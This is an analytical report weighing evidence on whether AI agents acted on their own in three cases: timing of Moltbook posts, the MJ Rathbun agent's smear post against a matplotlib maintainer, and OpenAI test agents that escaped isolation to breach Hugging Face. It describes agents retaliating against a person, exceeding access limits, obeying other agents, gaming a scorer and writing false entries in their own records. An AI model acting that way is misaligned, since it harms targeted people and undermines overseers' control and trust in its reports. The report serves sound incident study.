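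Her rule is that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, while irregular timing is only suggestive. A person is unlikely to post on the exact minute of every half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent may run off schedule because another user mentions it, a webhook starts a run, the service makes it wait and retry, or its owner's laptop shuts down. She is right about irregular timing, but regular timing doesn't show that an AI agent is doing the posting, because an owner's script can keep a perfect schedule too.

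Li's CoV leaves out comments and sub-second gaps, so it could not detect these bursts. An agent can therefore look human-influenced in one study and automated in the other without contradiction.

Missing data harms Lewis's method less than Li's. The dataset has 34 items by the agent void_watcher, while its live profile shows 44. A missing item makes the measured time between items longer, so it cannot create a false burst. However, the method can easily overlook automated agents. According to *Form Without Function*, a limit of 100 comments a day, with at least 20 seconds between them, dates from 31 January. The site does not seem to have enforced this limit on everyone, but an agent that obeyed it would leave no sub-second gaps between its comments.

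### Six hundred characters in under half a second

On the night of 28 January, an agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person typing 60 words a minute would need about 100 seconds to type that. Dominus's shortest gap, 0.000437 seconds, is less impressive because both comments were twelve characters long.

The gaps between an agent's comments measure how quickly the text was sent, not how quickly it was written. The agent eudaemon_0 once posted a 763-character comment 0.000872 seconds after a 704-character one. Writing the second comment in that time would have required about 875,000 characters a second, which is far too fast even for a language model, so it must have been ready before the first one was posted. Most likely the model had written several comments and the program sent them together. But a person could also have written the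 text beforehand, so the short gap doesn't show who wrote it.

Posting speed proves little by itself, as a spam campaign on 31 January shows. According to *When Agents Talk*, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, about 83 a second, carrying the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". A single operator was probably behind the campaign, and a short script could have posted a stored slogan that fast without a language model.

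Timing is therefore evidence of machine authorship only when the text is also long, varied and fitted to the conversation.

### The three main cases

Lewis examined three agents in detail.

| Agent | Posts | Comments | Time from first to last item | Example of a short gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eudaemon_0 | 310 | 6,224 | 10.3 days | 0.000872 seconds, between two long comments |
| Ronin | 32 | 490 | 8.8 days | 0.441 seconds |
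| void_watcher | 15 | 19 | 2.1 days | 0.49 seconds, between two replies |

The volume of eudaemon_0's output is the clearest sign of automation. Of the gaps between its comments, 48% were under five seconds and 19% were under one second. To match this output, a person awake for sixteen hours a day would have had to send something every minute and a half for ten days. Moltbook still suspended eudaemon_0 temporarily because it failed the site's test for machines. Lewis suggests that eudaemon_0's own security precautions caused the failure. It had recommended that agents have a separate sub-agent read Moltbook and pass on only summaries, and an agent that worked this way might never see the test.

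Ronin wrote mostly about practical matters such as memory files and usage limits, and the first rules of its builders' group included "No metaphysics." Of the 521 gaps between its comments, 225 were under five seconds and 34 were under one second. It also posted eleven bursts of comments. This timing is strong evidence that a program was sending Ronin's comments, though Lewis gives less detail about how well the comments in each burst fitted their threads.

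The best single piece of evidence comes from void_watcher, the least active of the three. On 31 January it posted a design for Moltspeak, a language for agents with four words for "I". Three other agents commented between 05:42:37 and 05:43:23 UTC. void_watcher began replying at 05:46:03 and posted all three replies within 1.1 seconds. In one it conceded a weakness that a commenter had pointed out, in another it accepted a suggestion for the next version, and in the third it explained that no fuller specification existed.

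Nobody could have written those replies before the comments appeared, which leaves about three and a half minutes for writing them. A quick typist could perhaps have written three short answers in that time and sent them with a script, but a model is a much more likely author.

Lewis's argument from the length of void_watcher's essays is weaker. On 31 January, void_watcher posted 11,353 words on subjects from cosmology to comparative religion. Nearly all of its activity fell within 8.3 hours, or about 23 words a minute. Many people can type faster than that, although few could compose such essays at that pace. A person could also have pasted them from a chatbot. Lewis concedes that the timing of the essays, unlike that of the replies, does not show that a machine wrote them.

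The study does not estimate how many of the 39,700 authors show similar signs, and Lewis's three agents are a poor guide to the rest because they were among the more interesting accounts on the site. Automated commenting was common, though. *Form Without Function* found that the first comment on a post typically arrived within 55 seconds.

### Five ways to get three fast replies

The void_watcher replies fit several arrangements between an owner and an agent.

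| What may have happened | Does it fit the timing? |
|---|---|
| A person typed and sent each reply separately | No |
| A person typed all three and a script sent them | Barely, if the person was quick |
| The owner told the agent to answer the new comments | Yes |
| The agent had a standing instruction to answer comments | Yes |
| The agent chose to answer without any such instruction | Yes |

The timing is very good at separating the first row from the last three, but it cannot separate the last three from one another. In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio

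P(timing | agent's own choice) ÷ P(timing | owner's order).

Suppose an agent with three replies to send puts them in one batch 30% of the time, whether or not its owner asked for them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, so seeing a batch doesn't change the odds that the owner asked for the replies. More such batches wouldn't change the odds either, because each one multiplies them by 1.

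Some Moltbook agents had standing instructions of this kind. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents on the site for a week, starting a session every 20 minutes. A shared HEARTBEAT.md told the agents to carry out all seven of its steps in order every session. The first step included replying to any comments on the agent's own posts. Each agent ran about 400 sessions. The models chose the words of their replies, but the researchers had written the instruction to reply before any of the comments existed.

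Li also found sub-second batches from the four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments, and attributed them to a human-run bot farm. Lewis attributes similar batches to an agent's loop. Both may be right about the accounts they examined.

### Posts about a site newer than the models

Lewis's other main argument concerns where the agents got their information about Moltbook. A language model learns from text gathered before its training ends and does not keep learning as people use it. Lewis checked the release notes of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral and found no major new model between Moltbook's opening and 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A model that wrote accurately about Moltbook during that week must therefore have got its information from its context.

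Some posts were accurate in ways that general knowledge could not explain. On 30 January eudaemon_0 listed three incidents that other agents had reported on the site. One agent had discovered it could read its user's passwords and keys, another had accidentally deleted its own memory, and a third had posted a destructive command disguised as self-help advice. Ronin's remarks about context window limits are less telling, since models trained in 2025 had plenty of material on that subject.

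This argument does not help to distinguish a model from a person, because a person could read Moltbook too. Lewis assumes that a model wrote the text and asks where the information came from. That suits her purpose of testing for what she calls autoreflection, a system's capacity to describe its own operating conditions, draw conclusions from them and build the results into how it runs.

She credits the information to the "agentic harness", meaning the files and software around the model. But the context also holds whatever the owner types. Information about Moltbook could reach an agent in several ways:

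- The site's own instructions
- Other agents' posts and comments
- Notes that the agent had saved in earlier sessions
- The persona file
- A message from the owner

If eudaemon_0's owner had sent it a message such as "agents keep getting into trouble on Moltbook, write a warning", the result could have been just as accurate. The list of incidents shows that the agent had received current information, but only the transcript would show where that information came from and whether a request came with it.

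Owners can also influence their agents without giving orders. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' activity on X, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly selected users. Some owners may have written these traits into their agents' files, but agents could also have picked up their owners' vocabulary and interests through everyday use. *Form Without Function* found only 1.9% overlap between the profile descriptions of agents and owners. The two findings are compatible, because a one-line profile reveals much less than a history of posts.

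*When Agents Talk* goes further, arguing that an agent's human creator determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it engages with. This claim is too strong, because the report counts MEMORY.md among the human-written files that define an agent, although OpenClaw agents commonly write that file themselves, and it acknowledges that some operators may give their agents a lot of latitude.

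### Writing a post and choosing to post it

Lewis opens with Tom, an agent whose account Wikipedia's editors had blocked. In a March 2026 blog post, Tom wrote of its Wikipedia articles, "I wrote those articles" and "I chose them." Editing times might support the first claim, but whether the second is true depends on what Tom's operator had asked for.

Her wording sometimes conflates the two. She describes the Moltbook texts as "produced unprompted" by the agents, but neither the bursts nor the training dates can establish that. Her theory allows for human influence, so it does not depend on this claim.

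The Dominus account can be cited as evidence of either an AI's initiative or human staging. Li traced the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January and supposed that a person wrote it. That post is probably Dominus's "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains", which Lewis cites, though neither paper makes the connection. If so, Dominus's rapid comments that night make it more likely that a model wrote the post. They do not prove it, because an owner can add a post by hand to an account that comments automatically. They also do not show whether the owner had suggested the subject. Dominus wrote in one comment that its human would tell it "you decide" when it asked for direction, but that is only the agent's description of its instructions.

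The same distinction matters for eudaemon_0, which campaigned for private messaging between agents. Its owner clearly did not type thousands of comments, but he could have prompted the campaign with one sentence.

eudaemon_0's use of Islamic ideas is a better candidate for initiative, since they had no obvious connection with selling the app. AI-Noon introduced *ikhlas* to the site on the morning of 29 January. eudaemon_0 first posted that evening and was using the word within hours. It also took up *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet, as a model for checking whether agents' add-on skills could be trusted. Other authors used *isnad* in 4,618 posts and comments, and they named eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon. Lewis infers that eudaemon_0 had saved the ideas in its own memory files. That may be right, but her only evidence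 is the public posts, and the messaging app could have kept the ideas in the agent's context instead.

An agent called samaltman left comments across Moltbook that tried to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Its owner, Waldemar, said it had gone rogue and begun the campaign by itself. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander did not believe him, partly because the plan seemed far beyond what other OpenClaw agents could manage. Even comments posted a millisecond apart would not have settled the disagreement, because a machine sent the comments in both explanations.

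## The MJ Rathbun attack on a software maintainer (February 2026)

On 11 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code, of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent's operator later said the agent had acted alone, much as Waldemar had said of samaltman. This time, Shambaugh collected evidence and estimated how likely the possible explanations were.

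### From a closed request to an apology

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), Rathbun's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, was created on 31 January. The agent opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) to replace one array function with a faster one in three places. The change was meant to cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

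In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the episode, Shambaugh describes closing the request as routine. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and the project had set this task aside for beginners. In his second post, he explains that he had spent longer writing up and benchmarking the task than it would have taken him to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to merge, no matter who submitted it.

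Rathbun replied with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It claimed that AI threatened Shambaugh and that he had "lashed out" to protect his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post from the closed request. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), contrasted Shambaugh's 25% speed-up, which the project had accepted, with Rathbun's rejected 36% speed-up. It listed what the agent had done under the heading "Counterattack" and included "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

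By 12 February, when Shambaugh published his first account, the agent had apologised in the discussion thread and in another post, but it was still sending code to other projects. The same day, Willison (2026) pointed out that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw. Six days after the attack, the operator posted an anonymous statement on Rathbun's blog. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub activity stopped.

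### What the operator had asked for

The operator described a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything it did. The operator had told Rathbun to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to schedule its own jobs for checking mentions and responding to issues, to blog frequently about its work, and to document its engagement on GitHub. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in his fourth post.

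These instructions cover much of what happened on 11 February. Once Shambaugh closed the request, Rathbun had standing orders to respond and to write about it, so a post complaining that matplotlib refuses code from agents would have shown little initiative. The instructions do not mention investigating the maintainer or speculating about his motives, so if the operator's account is true, the agent itself chose to do both.

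The operator says their messages were five to ten words long. When Rathbun reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". With that answer, the operator told Rathbun to drop OpenClaw's default practice of asking before unrequested public actions. Rathbun may have reported the closed request and received the same answer, in which case the operator could still truthfully deny ordering an attack.

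The denial is also badly worded. The operator denies instructing Rathbun to attack Shambaugh and denies reviewing the post, but between these denials writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that sentence is a confession, but the operator probably left out a "not", since the statement has many other slips. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the two clear denials and omits the sentence between them.

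### The forensic evidence, item by item

Whether a model wrote the post is a separate question from whether the operator asked for it, and most of the forensic evidence bears only on the first.

| Evidence | Did a model write the post? | Did the operator ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Strong evidence that software ran the account | No bearing |
| Speed of research and writing | Moderate evidence that it did | No bearing |
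| Writing style and invented details | Strong evidence that it did | No bearing |
| Apostrophe types | Weak evidence that it did | No bearing |
| Persona file | Little bearing | Moderate evidence against, if the file is genuine |
| Operator's short messages | No bearing | Weak evidence against |
| Apology and no further attacks | No bearing | Weak evidence against |
| Six days of silence | No bearing | Weak evidence for |
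| Missing private logs | Little bearing | Leaves both answers open |
| RATHBUN token | No bearing | Very weak evidence for |

**Continuous activity.** A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to chart the account's activity on GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that Rathbun worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. A person could hardly have kept that up, so software was running the account. Shambaugh overstates the case when he calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, because the operator could have sent it private messages throughout, and GitHub would have no record of them. A single order would not have disturbed the pattern, just as one dictated manifesto would hardly change the timing score of a Moltbook account that posts at regular intervals.

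The hour of the attack could be informative if it fell in the middle of the operator's night. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

Shambaugh argues that the research and two posts of about 1,000 words each came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. Rathbun's own account makes this less certain, because it says that everything from the code submission to the public fight took two hours. Someone typing 60 words a minute needs about 18 minutes for 1,100 words, which leaves time to look up a programmer's record. The argument would be much stronger if GitHub's records showed only a few minutes between the rejection and the post. Shambaugh has published the activity data, so others can check.

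*Two Hours of War* also records small technical mishaps. Rathbun had to give the full path to GitHub's command-line program because the short command failed. It posted a link in the wrong format, deleted it and tried again, and it saved its post in two folders to suit two website builders. An agent working through a command line would normally run into such details, though a person pretending to be an agent could invent them.

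The attack has the em dashes, bold text, lists and short lead-in questions that people associate with AI writing, while the operator's statement is rambling and contains spelling mistakes. This difference in style and the attack's invented details make it very likely that a model wrote it. But the model would have produced the same style at the same speed if the operator had typed "write a post about what this guy did".

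The operator's statement uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. Shambaugh infers that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it into the blog. The difference suggests that the two texts were produced in different ways, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the attack, because a person typing in a code editor would normally produce straight apostrophes too.

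The operator's brief replies fit a person who paid little attention, but the operator chose which messages to quote. The operator and Rathbun also describe the later guidance differently. The operator says that after hearing about the negative feedback, "all I said was 'you should act more professional'". Rathbun said in a GitHub comment that its instructions were to "work out issues with maintainers" and to avoid wasting tokens on arguments. Either the agent embellished or the operator sent more than they admit. The same comment says that Rathbun deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight. In his fourth post, he nonetheless counts the agent's comments about the timing of this guidance as evidence for autonomy.

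**The apology.** Shambaugh thinks that a troll would not have apologised or stopped after one attack. That is reasonable, but the operator's remark about professionalism may have prompted the apology, since it followed the first complaints. He also takes the fact that the attack stayed online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. The operator's own statement contradicts this, because it describes them answering Rathbun's reports of the criticism. They were present and left the post up. (Longterm Wiki says the post was later removed or renamed, which conflicts with Shambaugh's account.)

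Shambaugh treats the operator's six-day wait to come forward as evidence both for and against a deliberate attack. An operator who regretted an accident might have come forward sooner, but one who had ordered the attack might never have come forward at all. Fear of an angry crowd would explain the wait and the anonymity in either case. Leaving the agent running all that time is harder to excuse.

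The transcript of Rathbun's runs would show what came before the post, including any message from the operator. The operator published the persona file but not the transcript, and then announced that the virtual machine would be deleted. The companies whose models Rathbun used may have their own records, but the operator switched between providers, so an investigator would first have to find out which company's model was running that night.

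Somebody created a crypto coin called RATHBUN one to two hours after the story took off on Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the operator. The order of events supports him, because the attack was public before the coin existed. To plan the attack for profit, the operator would have had to guess that a rejected pull request would become world news, which depended largely on Shambaugh writing about it. The coin could have given the operator a reason to keep the agent running afterwards, but no published evidence shows that they owned any.

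### The persona file

Rathbun's SOUL.md opens with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The most relevant passage begins "Don't stand down" and tells the agent not to let humans or AI bully it and to "push back when necessary". Shambaugh observes that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He quotes Theahura, who writes the newsletter *Tech Things* and called the file "a very tame configuration".

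The file explains some features of the attack better than others. The advice in *Two Hours of War* to "fight back" closely resembles the file's instruction to push back. But the file also requires brevity, recommends "charm over cruelty" and says the "only real rule" is that the agent must not be an asshole. The 1,100-word personal attack went against all three. One of Shambaugh's readers, Évelyne, thought the attack was too different from the file and the rest of the blog for the agent to have written it unprompted. She suggested that the operator had been playing the character and took the rejection personally. Her point about the change in tone is fair, though a rejection was also an unusual occasion for the agent.

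The version of the file in the operator's statement matches one that Rathbun posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, and Shambaugh counts this as evidence that the file is genuine. This is weak evidence, because the operator controlled the account that published both. Neither copy shows what the file contained on 11 February. Shambaugh had asked for its full history, which would have settled the matter, but the operator supplied only the text.

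The operator says they don't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. They mention that Rathbun spent some time on Moltbook early on, so the agent could have picked up these attitudes there and added the lines itself, as OpenClaw's template allows.

Both lines nevertheless show signs that a person typed them. The free speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", a mistake that models rarely make. In the copy on Shambaugh's site, the "Don't stand down" passage has four curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has only straight ones. By the test that Shambaugh applied to the operator's statement, somebody pasted that passage in from elsewhere. This evidence is weak because copying can change apostrophes, and they are all straight in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's post. The agent could also have copied the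 passage from a web page. Even so, these signs suggest that the operator is the more likely author of the two lines that best explain the attack.

The file also has a rule that the agent must tell the user about any change it makes. If Rathbun wrote the lines and followed that rule, it told the operator about them. Some of the other lines may have resulted from the operator using OpenClaw's ready-made prompt for stronger opinions, rather than from the operator's own ideas or gradual drift.

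### Shambaugh's odds

In his fourth post Shambaugh set out three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent acted autonomously, without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving the post | 75% |
| The operator directed the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% |
| A human posed as an AI, and there was no agent | 5% |

He divides the autonomous explanation into two versions. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona file and the attack was a predictable result of negligence. In the other, the agent made the file combative by editing it. He doesn't give separate odds for the two versions, but he thinks the file was a mix, in which the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others.

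The 5% estimate that no agent existed is, if anything, too high, given the 59 hours of activity. To support that possibility, Shambaugh cites a figure that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but this misstates Li's result. His categories also don't clearly cover a mixed case, in which a real agent ran the account but the operator drafted this one post with a chatbot and uploaded it. The operator could have done so, since they published their own statement on the same blog.

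The 75% is harder to justify from the evidence he lists. If we leave aside the case with no agent, it implies odds of 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1, that the agent chose the attack. The activity record, speed and style don't raise those odds, because they would look the same if the operator had given an order. The operator's denial raises them only a little. Suppose an innocent operator would deny ordering the attack 95% of the time and a guilty one 80%. Someone who began at even odds should then move to 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%.

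The rest has to come from the persona file and from a judgment about how agents and people usually behave. On 12 February, before he had the activity data or the operator's statement, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". That was sensible, because operators did leave these agents unattended and few people would want to smear a stranger over a rejected code change that saved a few microseconds. But nobody knew how often an agent with such a file attacks someone after a rejection, or how often an operator orders it to, so the published evidence fits a 60% chance that the agent acted on its own about as well as a 75% chance.

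The 75% figure also depends on where the operator's responsibility begins. In his second post, Shambaugh treated a persona file that told the agent to retaliate like a direct order from a human. In his fourth, he counted a file that the operator had made combative as autonomous operation. "Push back when necessary" is close to the boundary between the two. A reader who considers it an instruction to retaliate would assign much of the 75% to the operator while accepting the same facts.

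Many later accounts leave out the uncertainty. Shambaugh is partly responsible, because all four of his posts, including the one that gives the odds, open with a summary stating that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece* presents the case as another example of AI going rogue. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a magazine article from mid-2026, states as fact that the agent wrote the post in retribution. The AI Incident Database is more careful and puts "Allegedly" in the title of its entry. Ars Technica had to withdraw its article because it contained quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

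### Does it matter who chose the attack?

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator or the agent decided to attack him. In his second post he calls this "a distinction with little difference". If the operator ordered the attack, anyone can now harass a stranger easily and anonymously, and one person with a hundred agents could target thousands. If the agent acted alone, software attacked a person who stood in its way. The agent's post also did damage regardless of whose idea it was. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

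A reader who signed as "ag" replied that "who actually did it is very important". The reader thought the operator very probably arranged the attack to punish Shambaugh, and that blurring who was responsible lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent malfunction. The reader also challenged Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to write such a post. They argued that a person would have asked for an emotional reply to discrimination, which sounds much more acceptable than a smear.

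*Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to the story, and a commenter, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He added that an AI cannot take responsibility. The operator is responsible either way, but the degree of blame differs, because someone who orders a smear intends the harm, while someone who tells an unsupervised agent to stop asking questions is careless about it. Another reader, Alex Z, made a similar point about blackmail, which requires intent under current law. A person who sent an agent to write code would almost certainly not be guilty of blackmail if the agent threatened someone.

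Shambaugh is right about the effect on the target, but estimates of future risk do depend on whether the operator ordered the attack. If 200,000 agents produce one unprompted attack a month, two million similar agents would produce about ten, even if none of their operators wished anybody harm. If the operator ordered this attack, the number of agents matters less than the number of people who want to hurt someone. The remedies differ too. Tracing agents to their operators would deter people who give malicious orders, but it would do less to stop an agent whose operator isn't paying attention. A rule requiring approval before each public post would help more in that case.

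Shambaugh's own description of the case also depends on whether the agent or its operator initiated the attack. He presents it as the first known case outside the laboratory of an AI acting against what people intended, and compares it with tests in which Anthropic's models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The attack would resemble those tests only if the agent chose it. If the operator ordered the post, the model failed to refuse a harmful request, which is a familiar problem. In his last post, Shambaugh concedes that the degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but maintains that it changes nothing for everyone else.

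### Rerunning the persona file

Researchers could use the published file to rerun the episode as an experiment, but no one appears to have published such a test. A basic version would give agents a copy of the matplotlib discussion in a closed test environment, have a simulated maintainer reject their code in Shambaugh's words, and count how many publish a personal attack. Some agents would get OpenClaw's default file, and others would get Rathbun's, either with or without the two lines that the operator could not date. The researchers would also need to vary the operator's instruction to blog frequently, since an agent that blogs less often has fewer chances to attack anyone.

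If 40 of 100 agents with Rathbun's file attacked the maintainer, compared with none using the default, the operator's story would be much easier to believe. Zero attacks in 100 runs would be less decisive, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce an occasional attack if enough agents had their code rejected.

Another experiment could test whether the file became combative without the operator's help. Researchers could start agents with the default file and the operator's first instructions, then let them read saved Moltbook pages for eleven days, the age of Rathbun's account when it attacked. They could then check whether lines like "Don't stand down" appear in the agents' files.

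The closest published experiment is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. In one part of it, the researchers ran all the agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied only SOUL.md. They gave no agent permission to edit the file, to prevent the "personality drift documented in" Shambaugh's posts. Shambaugh had suggested drift as a possible explanation but had not documented it. Keeping the persona file fixed makes its effect easier to measure, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether agents rewrite themselves into something like Rathbun.

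A faithful rerun also faces practical obstacles. The operator has not said which model wrote the attack, and models trained since February 2026 may have read about it. Using live web pages would also spoil the test. Shambaugh noticed that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research the case, and he attributed this to their safety filters. Two of his readers, Kim Bruning and Boxo McFoxo, offered a simpler explanation, that people had filled Rathbun's pages with a test string that makes Claude refuse to continue. Researchers would therefore need copies of the pages from before the story spread. Even then, reruns could show only how readily such a file leads to an attack. They could not rule out that the operator typed an order that night.

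## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the claim that it was staged (July 2026)

MJ Rathbun's operator never published the agent's transcript, so outsiders could only estimate how likely it was that the operator had ordered the attack on Shambaugh. Outside researchers were able to read the transcripts of a much more serious attack five months later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that no human had directed them, and some people replied that the company had staged the break-in for publicity.

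The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and limited internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

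### What the victim knew

Hugging Face went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose system it was. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first documented attacks led by an AI agent.

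The disclosure is good evidence that the breach happened, since a company gains little by announcing that someone has broken into its servers. But it could not show that nobody had ordered the attack. Hugging Face seems to have used "autonomous" to mean that software carried out the steps. It assumed an attacker was behind the software, perhaps using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. An attacker who typed one instruction and did nothing more could have left much the same log. The fast comments on Moltbook also could not show that nobody had ordered them.

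OpenAI seems to have discovered its part in the incident by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask if the breach affected it. On 20 July, while investigating suspicious activity in its systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

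### What the transcripts show

Investigators needed OpenAI's private records to find out whether anyone had ordered the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had just urged companies to log such incidents and open the worst ones to independent investigation. OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented their findings on 26 August.

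They relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR traced the idea of the attack from agent to agent. On 9 July, one agent noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset that might be useful and asked the others whether anyone could log in. Another agent found working credentials the next day. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others left their existing projects to join in.

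METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 of these agents gave as they joined. The model tagged 97 agents as wanting information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, and 25 as following another agent's assignment. None of the reasons it found was an order from a person, but METR did not have time to check the sorting closely.

The investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and attributed six more to an agent or its script, which left one unexplained. METR did this to test whether its transcripts were complete, but the result is also evidence about who wrote the messages. If people had written a tenth of them, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included more than one that matched no agent.

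A single human order among some 63,000 messages is harder to rule out, because a sample of 100 would miss it more than 99% of the time. But agents that read such an order would probably have mentioned it in their reasoning, as they mentioned assignments from each other.

The original instructions are also evidence against the claim that a human ordered the attack. They told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

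Some agents followed orders from other agents. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorisation and ran the code. It showed little initiative of its own, but no person had asked for this, so the initiative came from the agents as a group.

### The terms of METR's access

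OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself. METR also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated.

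METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read, so METR needed agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

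OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that, when drafting and redacting, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

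The more serious limitation is that OpenAI supplied the records. For the first two visits, it selected about 285 transcripts. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only 3 in that set. OpenAI ran its own check and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%. After METR reported the gap, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple text search that METR could understand and test. With these transcripts, METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but it still had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had edited them.

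The agents also put false entries about their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not human investigators. The false entries are not evidence of a hidden operator, but they make an outside copy of the evidence more valuable. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and its account matches the transcripts on when the agents lost access, 13 July.

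### What people had set up

Even if nobody ordered the attack, people had created most of the conditions for it.

| Part of the test | What people had set | What nobody had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One program and one named flaw | An attack on another company |
| Teamwork | Each agent on its own, after some training in teams | A shared board with coordinators and assignments |
| Internet | No access | Use of outside services |
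| Scoring | Credit for retrieving the flag | A campaign to find out how the scorer worked |
| Oversight | Reduced safeguards and no monitoring of reasoning | False entries in the agents' records |

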